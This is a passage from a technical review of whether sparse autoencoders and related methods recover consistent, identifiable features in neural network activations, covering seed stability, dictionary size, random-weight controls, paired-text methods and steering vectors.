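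Linear identifiability theorems show that some networks learn the hidden variables behind their data up to an invertible linear map, and sparsity could remove the remaining ambiguity. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) propose a three-step analysis. Identifiability theory first establishes that the activations are a linear function of the hidden variables. Sparse coding then separates these variables. Finally, because the true variables are unknown, interpretability measures are used to check the result.

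Counting non-zero coefficients does not depend on the coordinates of the activations, unlike ranking directions by variance. Suppose the activations are h = Mu, where M is an unknown invertible matrix and u = Bz is a sparse combination of atoms. Then h = (MB)z, so the dictionary changes from B to MB but the code z does not. The spark is also unchanged, because MBz is zero exactly when Bz is. Coherence, the restricted isometry constant and squared reconstruction error do depend on the coordinates, so a trained SAE may still find different atoms in different coordinates.

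The weak point is that Klindt and colleagues assume an invertible map from variables to activations, but want to recover more variables than the network has dimensions. A linear map into fewer dimensions can be one-to-one only on a restricted set of values. For k-sparse codes, this is the spark condition. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues doesn't supply such a restriction, because it recovers a hidden vector that clusters by class without showing that the vector is a sparse combination of features. Combining the two steps therefore requires separate assumptions that the codes are sparse and that the features combine in enough different ways.

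Klindt and colleagues found some evidence for linearity. They compared an image network's activations for a picture of two objects with the sum of its activations for pictures of each object alone. The two were close for an elephant and a pink ball, and across ten further examples the match was significantly better than a baseline. This supports approximate additivity for a few pairs of objects, a much weaker claim than linearity in every variable.

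For the third step, Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues, who compared sparse, non-negative word vectors with vectors from singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. People tried to spot a word that did not belong in a list of a dimension's highest-scoring words. They succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the sparse dimensions and 46 per cent with the others. This is good evidence that sparse axes are easier to interpret, but weaker evidence that they are the true variables, since an atom that merges two features which always occur together could be just as easy to label. The two sets of word vectors also predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

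## Whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features twice

The uniqueness theorems assume exact solutions, which trained SAEs do not reach. Researchers can still test stability by training an SAE twice on the same activations with different random seeds and comparing the learned features. These comparisons have produced results as different as 30 per cent agreement and an average similarity of 0.80, partly because they use different measures.

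### Matching two dictionaries

The atoms of an SAE come in no particular order, so atom 5 in one run may correspond to atom 900 in another. Comparing two runs therefore starts with pairing the atoms of their dictionaries one to one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total cosine similarity without trying every possible pairing.

Suppose one run has atoms at 0 and 50 degrees in a plane, and the other has atoms at 20 and −30 degrees. Pairing the closest atoms first would match 0 with 20 (cosine 0.94), which leaves 50 with −30 (cosine 0.17). The Hungarian algorithm instead matches 0 with −30 and 50 with 20. Both pairs are 30 degrees apart, so the total cosine rises from 1.11 to 1.73.

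Song and colleagues summarize the match by its mean cosine similarity:

(1/K) × the largest possible value of Σ |aᵢ · b_m(i)|,

where a and b are unit-length atoms from the two runs and m is a matching. The absolute value treats an atom and its opposite as a perfect match, which is too generous for SAEs with non-negative codes. Unrelated dictionaries also score above zero. In 768 dimensions, an atom's closest match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.15 in absolute value.

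A stricter summary is the share of atoms whose match is close enough. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the dictionaries twice, once by their atoms and once by the vectors the encoder uses to read the activations. They count an atom as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They also tried replacing the matching with each atom's nearest neighbour in the other run. In the example above, this would assign both atoms of the first run to the atom at 20 degrees and ignore the one at −30. On trained SAEs, however, the two approaches gave almost the same share.

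Nelson and colleagues measure whether the two SAEs describe a given activation vector in the same way, which neither summary shows. They encode the vector with both SAEs, renumber the atoms in one code to match the other, and divide the number of atoms active in both codes by the number active in either. If each code has 40 active atoms and they share 20, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33.

### Atoms that recur and atoms that do not

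Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random initialization differed. Two runs shared 42 per cent of their atoms. For TopK SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent.

The similarities of the matched pairs formed two groups, one high and one low. Atoms without a close match were therefore mostly unrelated to their assigned partners rather than slightly rotated copies of them.

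In nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the atoms in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each of the eight had an independent 42 per cent chance of containing a given atom, only about 1 per cent of atoms would be missing from all of them. The atoms that runs share must therefore be largely the same from run to run, and each run adds many of its own. The curve that best fitted the results levelled off above zero, which suggests that some atoms would remain unique however many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

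Some of the unshared atoms are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each atom and then use it to predict which texts would activate the atom. Atoms found in more runs scored higher on average, but some found in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions from its explanation were right 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The atom matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. An analyst with a single SAE would therefore miss features that another seed would have found.

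Agreement between runs fell as the dictionary grew and as more atoms were active at once, and rose with longer training. Longer training also tends to increase absorption of general atoms by specific ones, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between runs. They attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many local optima, and a run's starting point determines which one it reaches.

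### An average similarity of 0.80

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 atoms, on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens. The TopK SAEs reached a mean similarity of about 0.80 across three runs.

Atoms that were active more often matched their partners more closely. The 33 most active atoms had an average similarity of 0.96 with their partners, whereas the 127 least active, which responded to fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, averaged 0.51. The pattern was less regular in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where the rarest atoms were also the least likely to recur, but many unmatched atoms were active more often than the atoms that appeared in every run.

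Matched atoms with high cosine similarity usually had similar meanings. Song and colleagues generated an explanation for each atom in a matched pair and had a language model rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. These averages are rough because each range had only 20 pairs, but they support using cosine similarity as a proxy for shared meaning.

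Frequency matters partly because an SAE with fewer atoms than features has to leave some features out, and it gives common features more than their share of the atoms. In one test on synthetic data, an SAE had 80 atoms for 800 features, which were divided into ten equal groups. The most common group occurred ten times as often as the rarest. According to the formula that Song and colleagues fitted to the results, about 38 atoms went to the most common group and only one or two to the rarest. Which rare features an SAE learns can then depend on the seed.

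SAEs also agree less with one another when they have more atoms than there are true features. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, SAEs matched the true dictionary with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several atoms can represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different ones. Part of the gap comes from the measure, because matching 160 atoms to 80 features leaves half the atoms out of the average, while matching two runs includes them all.

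SAEs from different runs can also match one another better than they match the true features. In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, similarity between runs tracked similarity to the true features and was usually a little lower, so they propose it as a practical lower bound on recovery. The bound fails in the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, where TopK SAEs matched one another at 0.57 but the true dictionary at only 0.48, so they shared some errors.

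### Why both results can be right

The same two dictionaries could have an average cosine of 0.80 and only 42 per cent of their feature pairs above a threshold of 0.7. This would happen if 42 per cent of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69.

The choice of measure explains only part of the difference, because the real similarities were not distributed like this. The SAEs in the first experiment were also more stable. If matched pairs have cosines of either 0.9 or 0.3, the mean is 0.55 when 42 per cent of the pairs have a cosine of 0.9, and a mean of 0.80 requires 83 per cent. The published details fit this calculation. In Song and colleagues' comparison, 83 per cent of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. In the Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, the average was 0.72 for pairs on which the two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall mean must have been below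 0.80.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms and a different part of the network, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest similarity between runs. The SAEs behind the 42 per cent figure were not tuned for stability. Nelson and colleagues later obtained 0.81 for TopK SAEs on the same model with a standard training recipe and only 4,096 atoms, so a figure near 0.80 does not always require such tuning. Neither result covers the much larger dictionaries that researchers train on large models, where the Llama result suggests that agreement is lower.

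### TopK against ReLU

The two groups disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on GPT-2 and found more overlap between seeds for standard (ReLU) SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They suggest that TopK training is less stable because a small change in an activation vector can abruptly replace one active atom with another. They also cite earlier work in which more than 90 per cent of the atoms in smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 recurred across seeds.

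Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia, where TopK SAEs and a close variant had the highest similarity, while ReLU SAEs had many rarely active atoms that matched poorly. TopK SAEs also recovered the true atoms far better in their synthetic test.

TopK's advantage in the synthetic test arises partly because Song and colleagues set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. On Pythia, they tuned each architecture separately for similarity between runs, so the SAEs may also have differed in sparsity. They describe the 30 per cent overlap on Llama as a result for standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose state that those SAEs used TopK. The overlap is therefore evidence that TopK can be unstable at scale, rather than of a weakness in ReLU.

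Neither architecture is clearly more stable in general. A fair test would train both on the same activations, with the same number of atoms and the same average number of active atoms, and report both the mean similarity and the share of matched atoms.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Even if SAEs learned the same features from every seed, an analyst would still have to choose the number of atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this choice changes which features an SAE finds. The experiments used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 atoms on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

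One test, called stitching, adds an atom from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the smaller SAE lacked the information in that atom, and rises if it already had an equivalent atom, because the reconstruction then includes the same contribution twice. For example, a component that should have size 3 would be reconstructed with size 6.

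On GPT-2, adding an atom from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to reduce the reconstruction error if its cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and to increase the error if its similarity to at least one was above 0.7. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse on tokens where that atom was active, which suggests that it did not capture this information at all.

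Random seeds probably do not explain most of these differences. The SAEs on GPT-2 were ReLU SAEs, and earlier work had found that over 90 per cent of the atoms in such SAEs recurred across seeds. Here, 43 per cent of the atoms in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart.

Some atoms in the larger SAEs resembled several atoms in a smaller one and seemed to combine them. Sparsity favours such combinations. A dictionary can describe texts in four languages and five genres with nine atoms, one for each language and one for each genre, so that two are active per text. With 20 atoms, it can instead use one for each pairing of language and genre, so that only one is active per text. This code is sparser, but its atoms no longer separate language from genre.

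Leask and colleagues looked for these combinations with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the atoms of another SAE instead of on network activations. It represented 49,152 GPT-2 atoms using 2,304 meta-atoms, with about four active for each atom. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only explanations of an atom's meta-atoms picked out that atom from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

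The meta-atoms also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which is good evidence that larger dictionaries contain combinations of units that smaller dictionaries represent separately. It doesn't show that those units are basic, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance among the atoms, and its own units depend on its size. Leask and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, because no single size they tested gave a complete set of indivisible features.

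### The same dictionary with different codes

As the earlier five-atom dictionary showed, the same atoms can describe an activation vector in more than one way. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries this is always possible. A small case has two active atoms and these four unit directions in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

The vector (3, 3) is 3 times the sum of the first two atoms and also 2.24 times the sum of the last two. Either pair can represent every vector in the plane, so an encoder that uses one pair can produce the same reconstructions as an encoder that uses the other.

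The general theorem uses the same idea, placing all the atoms in a k-dimensional subspace, where k is the number of active atoms. It shows that every continuous encoder then has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs. A trained SAE would not normally learn such a dictionary, because the dictionary could not represent anything outside the subspace. The theorem also allows encoders that a real SAE could not implement. It therefore proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but not that trained SAEs have unstable codes.

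### A condition on the combinations that occur

The restricted isometry property excludes such ambiguities, but no practical method can check it for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate version that applies only to combinations found in the data. For any two inputs, they combine the active atoms into one set and require the property's bounds on length to hold for every code that uses only atoms in that set. This excludes nearly parallel atoms, and larger groups of nearly dependent atoms, if they occur within such a set.

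They measure the condition by the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S, the table of dot products between atoms in S. For two atoms with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the measure equals c². For a larger set, it is the sum of each atom's squared cosines with the others, averaged over the set. Adding this measure to the training loss pushes atoms that are active together closer to perpendicular.

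However, a low average does not show that the condition holds. Among 80 atoms, two identical ones would violate the condition completely but raise the average by only 0.025. For comparison, 80 random directions in 768 dimensions give an average of about 0.10, and a standard TopK SAE on Pythia gave 0.18.

The main theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are small enough and they satisfy several other assumptions:

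1. The approximate isometry condition holds for both SAEs.
2. For every atom, some two inputs have that atom and no other active atom in common, so features that always occur together violate the assumption.
3. For each set of active atoms that occurs, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region with k dimensions.
4. The activations have a maximum length, and the error is below a fixed bound on every input.

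The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's, except that the subspaces and atoms of the two SAEs only have to be close, not identical. The isometry condition keeps different subspaces far enough apart for this to work.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues found a gap in the proof while translating it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof requires k sufficiently varied inputs that all activate one set of atoms in the first SAE and one set in the second. The original third assumption did not guarantee that such inputs exist. The version given above does, and the result still holds under it.

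The theorem's error limit is far below the errors of current SAEs. Even if the relevant atoms are perpendicular, the limit is ζ/(24√k), where ζ measures how varied the codes are and cannot exceed their length. For k = 40 and activation vectors of length 1, this is at most about 0.007. The SAEs on Pythia had typical errors of about 0.4, roughly 60 times larger. The theorem explains why lower error and better-separated atoms could improve stability, but it does not guarantee stability for these SAEs.

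### Testing the more identifiable designs

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the penalty on overlapping atoms. iSAE-ME also replaces the single-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

The revisions can correct errors that a simple encoder cannot avoid. In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the true code was (1, 1), but reading along the atoms gave (1.6, 1.6) because each reading included 0.6 times the other atom's coefficient. If each revision subtracts 0.6 times the other atom's current coefficient from the original reading, both coefficients go from 1.6 to 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 and 1.08, approaching the correct value of 1.

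The synthetic data came from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The SAEs for Pythia-160M had the same dimensions and 40 active atoms. The results for different seeds were as follows:

| Data | Model | Squared error | Mean similarity of atoms | Overlap of active codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
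| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative coefficients helped greatly on synthetic data, but the data suited this change because the true coefficients had both signs. An ordinary TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent every direction and its opposite, and it had only 4,096. The revised encoder then made the SAE almost perfectly stable.

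On Pythia, the same encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error and the least stable atoms and codes, so choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction error alone would mean choosing the least stable one. The pattern was similar on the image network DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different training runs of the more flexible encoder reach different local optima. No single design improved both reconstruction and stability over TopK on Pythia, although they describe their designs as improving both.

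The Pythia results also show that similar dictionaries don't guarantee similar codes. The TopK atoms had a mean similarity of 0.81, close to the figure that Song and colleagues reported, but the code overlap was 0.40, so two runs agreed on only about 23 of the 40 active atoms. For AbsTopK, they agreed on about 31.

The effect of the overlap penalty is less clear. On Pythia, it separated the atoms better but reduced the code overlap from 0.63 to 0.53. When Nelson and colleagues used a separate algorithm to find codes for the same dictionaries, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47. The SAE's own encoder was more consistent than this algorithm with or without the penalty, possibly because encoders from different seeds resolve ambiguous cases in similar ways. Codes could then be stable even when the dictionary permits several descriptions.

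The more stable SAEs were not more useful in tests from *SAEBench*. All four designs detected known concepts with an accuracy of 0.91. AbsTopK, the most stable design on Pythia, scored lowest in the test that removes atoms associated with one class and checks for side effects on other classes.

### Imposing an order

Researchers can also make training runs agree by adding a rule that favours one solution. The value of that agreement depends on whether the rule reflects something in the data.

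An ordering rule like PCA's can fix the axes that an ordinary linear autoencoder leaves undetermined. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) adds an order by training the network to reconstruct its input from only the first few components, choosing the number at random at each step. If the directions must be perpendicular, the unique best solution is the principal components in order of variance, which may not be the sources.

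The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues applies this rule to sparse dictionaries. It first selects the active atoms, then drops all those after a randomly chosen position in the dictionary, so early atoms receive the most training. Wang and colleagues give a theorem that training recovers the true atoms in order of frequency. The theorem assumes that the true dictionary is already unique apart from order and scale, so the ordering rule only settles the order of the atoms, which was a harmless ambiguity.

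The theorem also appears to need further conditions. Suppose two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are each active alone in half the texts, with strength 1, and training drops the second atom half the time. The true atoms reconstruct every text perfectly when both are available. When only the first is available, half the texts have a squared error of 1, so the average loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A single atom halfway between the two features gives a squared error of 0.2 on every text, whether or not the second atom is available. Under the ordered objective, a mixture of the features therefore has a lower loss than the true atoms.

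On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAE's atoms came out in much the same order in different runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Its early atoms were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct from a few nested groups of atoms. But the Matryoshka SAEs were more stable over the whole dictionary.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on two different text collections using Pythia-70M. When the runs started from the same seed, the ordered SAEs had nearly identical orders and a mean similarity of 0.8. Some of this agreement may not come from learning. The researchers suggest that later atoms barely moved from their initial positions, and atoms that start in the same position and never move will match. Runs with different seeds avoid this problem, and they agreed less.

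The synthetic data had a true order because the researchers made some features more common than others. On text, the order might partly reflect how often features occur or how much they contribute to reconstruction. Agreement between runs cannot establish this, because the training objective rewards an order in every run.

### Keeping atoms close to the data

An atom in an ordinary SAE can point anywhere in activation space. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) restricts each atom to a weighted average of activation vectors from the data, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every atom lies within the convex hull of those vectors. Different runs therefore build their atoms from the same vectors.

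The experiments compared this design with five dictionary learning methods on four vision models, at five levels of sparsity. Small changes to the dataset could substantially alter the dictionary of an ordinary SAE. Older dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The archetypal constraint made SAEs more stable.

The constraint can help or harm recovery, depending on how features occur in the data. If a feature sometimes appears alone, its activation vector points along the feature's direction, so the constraint allows the true atom. In the earlier example, where two features always occur together, every activation vector lies well inside the angle between the two feature directions, and so does every weighted average of these vectors. The archetypal SAE therefore cannot learn either true direction, even if it gives the same answer on every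 run.

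## Using interventions, paired data and the network's own computation

A dictionary that every training run reproduces can still consist of directions the network never uses. PCA, ICA and ordinary sparse autoencoders are fitted to the activations of one layer without regard to what later layers do with them, so they can find structure that comes from the data alone.

Suppose two inputs x and y each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the network processes them separately. In a layer whose activations are x and y, PCA returns their sum and their difference, and the sum explains 95 per cent of the variance. These components reflect a correlation in the data that the network does not use.

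Activations also contain by-products of computation. Suppose three neurons have the values ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer computes the first plus twice the second plus twice the third. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this sum is 0, 1, 4 and 9, which equals x². The next layer depends only on the projection of the activations onto the direction (1, 2, 2). If the four values of x are equally common, the first principal component is proportional to (1, 0.74, 0.33). It explains 95 per cent of the variance but lies 36 degrees from the direction the next layer uses. The projections onto both directions rise with x, so an analyst who looked only at the top-scoring inputs would not notice the difference.

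Here we could read the right direction directly from the next layer's weights. This becomes much harder if a layer computes tens of thousands of such functions in superposition, because the groups of neurons then overlap.

Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. The sparsest dictionary may give each pairing of language and genre its own atom even if every later layer uses language and genre separately. Some interpretability researchers conclude that a decomposition must use information about the network's computation, taken from other layers, gradients or weights.

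One reply is that weights have no meaning without data. An analyst who knows exactly how a classifier separates A from B still can't tell whether the classifier is safe without knowing what A and B are. This is a good reason to keep studying activations on real inputs, but it doesn't justify ignoring the later layers.

Training also tends to preserve structure that helps with the task, so the information in the activations should overlap with the information the network uses. The factual-recall experiments on Gemma 2 support this, since an SAE trained on activations alone found directions that mattered for recall. And a monitor that only has to detect a topic can rely on information the network doesn't use, though changing the direction it reads may not change the network's behaviour.

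### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, which makes it a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
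- the model at initialization, before any training
- a model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings and unembeddings kept
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation

For each of 100 atoms per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on texts that activated the atom. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in texts activated the atom.

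In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one. Two earlier studies, one of one-layer transformers and one of transformers trained on chess, had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ because useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in text, need not be rare.

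Random weights can produce explainable atoms because they don't destroy sparse structure. If an activation vector is x = Dz with a sparse code z, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The atoms change but the code stays the same. Text is already sparse, since each position holds one token from a large vocabulary. A transformer with random weights can pass that information on, and an SAE can then find easily explained atoms for individual words.

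The atoms did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In the randomized models, they tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as more abstract features would.

The experiment shows that a high average score does not prove an SAE has found learned features. It does not show that the atoms of trained models are artefacts, and Heap and colleagues do not claim this. An SAE may describe a random network correctly, because the network carries information about the current token. An analyst needs the random control to know how much of a score comes from that information.

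### Differences between paired texts

Paired texts supply information that a pile of unrelated texts does not. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs that differ in several concepts at once, without anyone recording which ones. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of texts that share some concepts and differ in others. One of their pairs describes a pretty pink matte frame and an ugly grey metallic one. Both frames are round, so the shape and the object stay the same.
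2. Record the final-layer activation vector at the last token of each text, and subtract one from the other.
3. Encode the difference with a linear map and rebuild it with another, allowing a constant offset in each.
4. Minimize the reconstruction error, subject to a limit on the average number of non-zero coefficients. In practice, the limit applies to the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimize.

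Subtraction removes everything the texts share. If the activations are h = Ac, where c lists the strengths of all concepts, then

h̃ − h = A(c̃ − c) = A_V δ.

Here V is the set of concepts that differ in at least one pair, A_V contains their directions, and δ contains the changes. The method has to recover only the directions in A_V, however many other concepts the network represents.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the decoder recovers these directions, up to order and scale, under these assumptions:

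- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions in A_V are linearly independent, so V has no more concepts than the layer has dimensions.
- The changes span all the dimensions of V.
- For any two concepts in V, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first.
- When a set of concepts changes, the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

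The code must also have one coefficient per concept in V, and the sparsity limit must equal the true average number of changed concepts.

The proof has two stages. Perfect reconstruction determines A_V up to an invertible linear map. Any map that does more than reorder and rescale the concepts would make the code less sparse on average, so the sparsity limit excludes it.

Suppose language alone changes in a third of the pairs, formality alone in another third, and both in the rest. The true code has 1.33 non-zero coefficients on average. A code that uses the sum and difference of the two changes almost always needs 2, so it exceeds the limit.

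Now suppose language changes in every pair and formality in half of them. The true code has 1.5 non-zero coefficients on average. But if d₁ is the language direction and d₂ the formality direction, then for any number c,

d₁δ₁ + d₂δ₂ = d₁(δ₁ + cδ₂) + (d₂ − c d₁)δ₂.

The new code is just as sparse, so the supposed formality direction can include any amount of the language direction. The analyst needs pairs that differ in formality but not in language. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem on sparse dictionaries assumes another form of the same condition.

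The assumption about continuous sizes matters too. If every change had size 1 or −1 and both concepts changed in 80 per cent of the pairs, the true code would average 1.8 non-zero coefficients. A code using the sum and difference would average 1.2, so choosing the sparsest code would select it instead of the true one. The same failure occurs in the earlier example of two equally strong features that are active only in computer code.

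The assumption about the size of V is harder to meet. Joshi and colleagues suggest that analysts can form pairs by sampling any two prompts from a dataset. Such pairs are easy to collect, but V includes every concept that differs in any pair. In a varied dataset, that could be nearly every concept the network represents, and under superposition a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The guarantee is therefore more likely to hold for a dataset in which only a limited set of concepts ever changes.

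Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B. They matched code coefficients to known concepts and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 is perfect. The table compares the SSAE with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the concept labels:

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
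| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, both can change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The first two datasets are weak tests of the theorem because only one concept varies in them, so there is nothing to mix it with. The fourth is the most convincing test because the concepts are correlated across texts but each difference contains only one of them. The SSAE can therefore separate them, while the SAE mostly fails. On the realistic datasets in the last four rows, the SSAE's advantage is smaller, and for refusal it is well within the variation between runs.

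The SSAE also helped with steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the output. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, still worked on words for household objects, whereas the SAE vectors did no better than simple baselines. When Joshi and colleagues made the code larger than V, steering became more accurate even though the correlation with the true concepts fell substantially. Accurate steering is therefore not a reliable sign that a method has identified the concepts.

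### Datasets filtered by concept

Filtering datasets by concept is another way to add information. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) start with an unfiltered dataset, such as photographs of objects, and add filtered versions, such as photographs of dark red objects. They assume that hidden variables z generate the data through an invertible, possibly nonlinear function, and that a concept is a linear function a·z of those variables.

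Filtering for a concept value b is imprecise, so they model it as multiplying the original density p(z) by a Gaussian factor:

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(b − a·z)²/2σ²).

Comparing two filtered datasets shows why this identifies the concept. In the logarithm of their density ratio, p(z) and the squared terms cancel, which leaves

ln p_b(z) − ln p_b′(z) = (b − b′)(a·z)/σ² + constant.

A classifier trained to distinguish the two datasets estimates this quantity, which is the concept's reading up to scale and shift. The nonlinear function affects both densities in the same way, so its effect also cancels. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence alone can't identify nonlinearly mixed sources, but here the filtering provides the additional information needed. Correlations between concepts in the original data also cancel, because they are part of p(z).

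For n concepts, n + 2 datasets are typically enough, including the unfiltered one. An analyst interested in 5 concepts among 1,000 hidden variables would need about 7 datasets, whereas methods that recover every variable typically need about 1,000. A filter can combine concepts, and the method doesn't require knowing which concepts each filter used. But for any two concepts, some filter must use the first without the second, as in the SSAE theorem. The filter values must also vary enough.

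The guarantee from Rajendran and colleagues allows nonlinear mixing and any number of other variables, but the filtered datasets have to be built, and the Gaussian model of filtering has to be roughly right. The SSAE requires only unlabelled pairs as data, but it assumes linearity and a limited V. It recovers the directions in which concepts shift the activations, while filtering recovers how strongly each concept is present. Neither theorem establishes whether later layers use the concept.

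In synthetic tests with two to four concepts among three to eight hidden variables, the recovered readings had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues used their framework to steer LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent. They assumed the model already represented truthfulness linearly, so this experiment doesn't test the theorem.

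### Whether steering identifies a direction

If adding a vector to the activations makes a model more polite, it is tempting to say that the vector represents politeness. But other vectors may have the same effect. For a small steering strength α, the logits o change approximately linearly:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. The null space of J is the set of vectors that J maps to zero. If v₀ is in the null space, then

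J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the linearized output.

In the earlier example of a network that depends only on 2h₁ − h₂, J is (2, −1) and its null space contains (1, 2). Adding (2, −1), (3, 1) or (2.5, 0) to the activations raises the output by the same amount, 5, because these vectors differ from each other by multiples of (1, 2).

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to claim that steering vectors are fundamentally non-identifiable. The algebra is correct, but it applies only if the null space of J contains a nonzero vector. A language model has many more logits than activation dimensions, so J can have full rank, and then there is no such vector. Many directions may have little effect on the logits, but the argument requires directions that have no effect.

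J also depends on the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space of J for every prompt. Suppose the output depends only on h₁ for one prompt, only on h₂ for another and only on h₃ for a third. Each null space is a plane, but the three planes share only the zero vector, so no two distinct vectors are equivalent on all three prompts.

Behavioural tests are more fundamentally limited, because they measure much less than the full set of logits. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations, and let g be the gradient of a politeness score with respect to the logits. Requiring a vector v to raise the score by 1 on one prompt gives one equation, gᵀJv = 1, but v may have 4,096 unknown entries. Using more prompts or requiring other behaviours to stay the same adds equations, but a test of one trait on similar prompts still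 leaves most of v undetermined.

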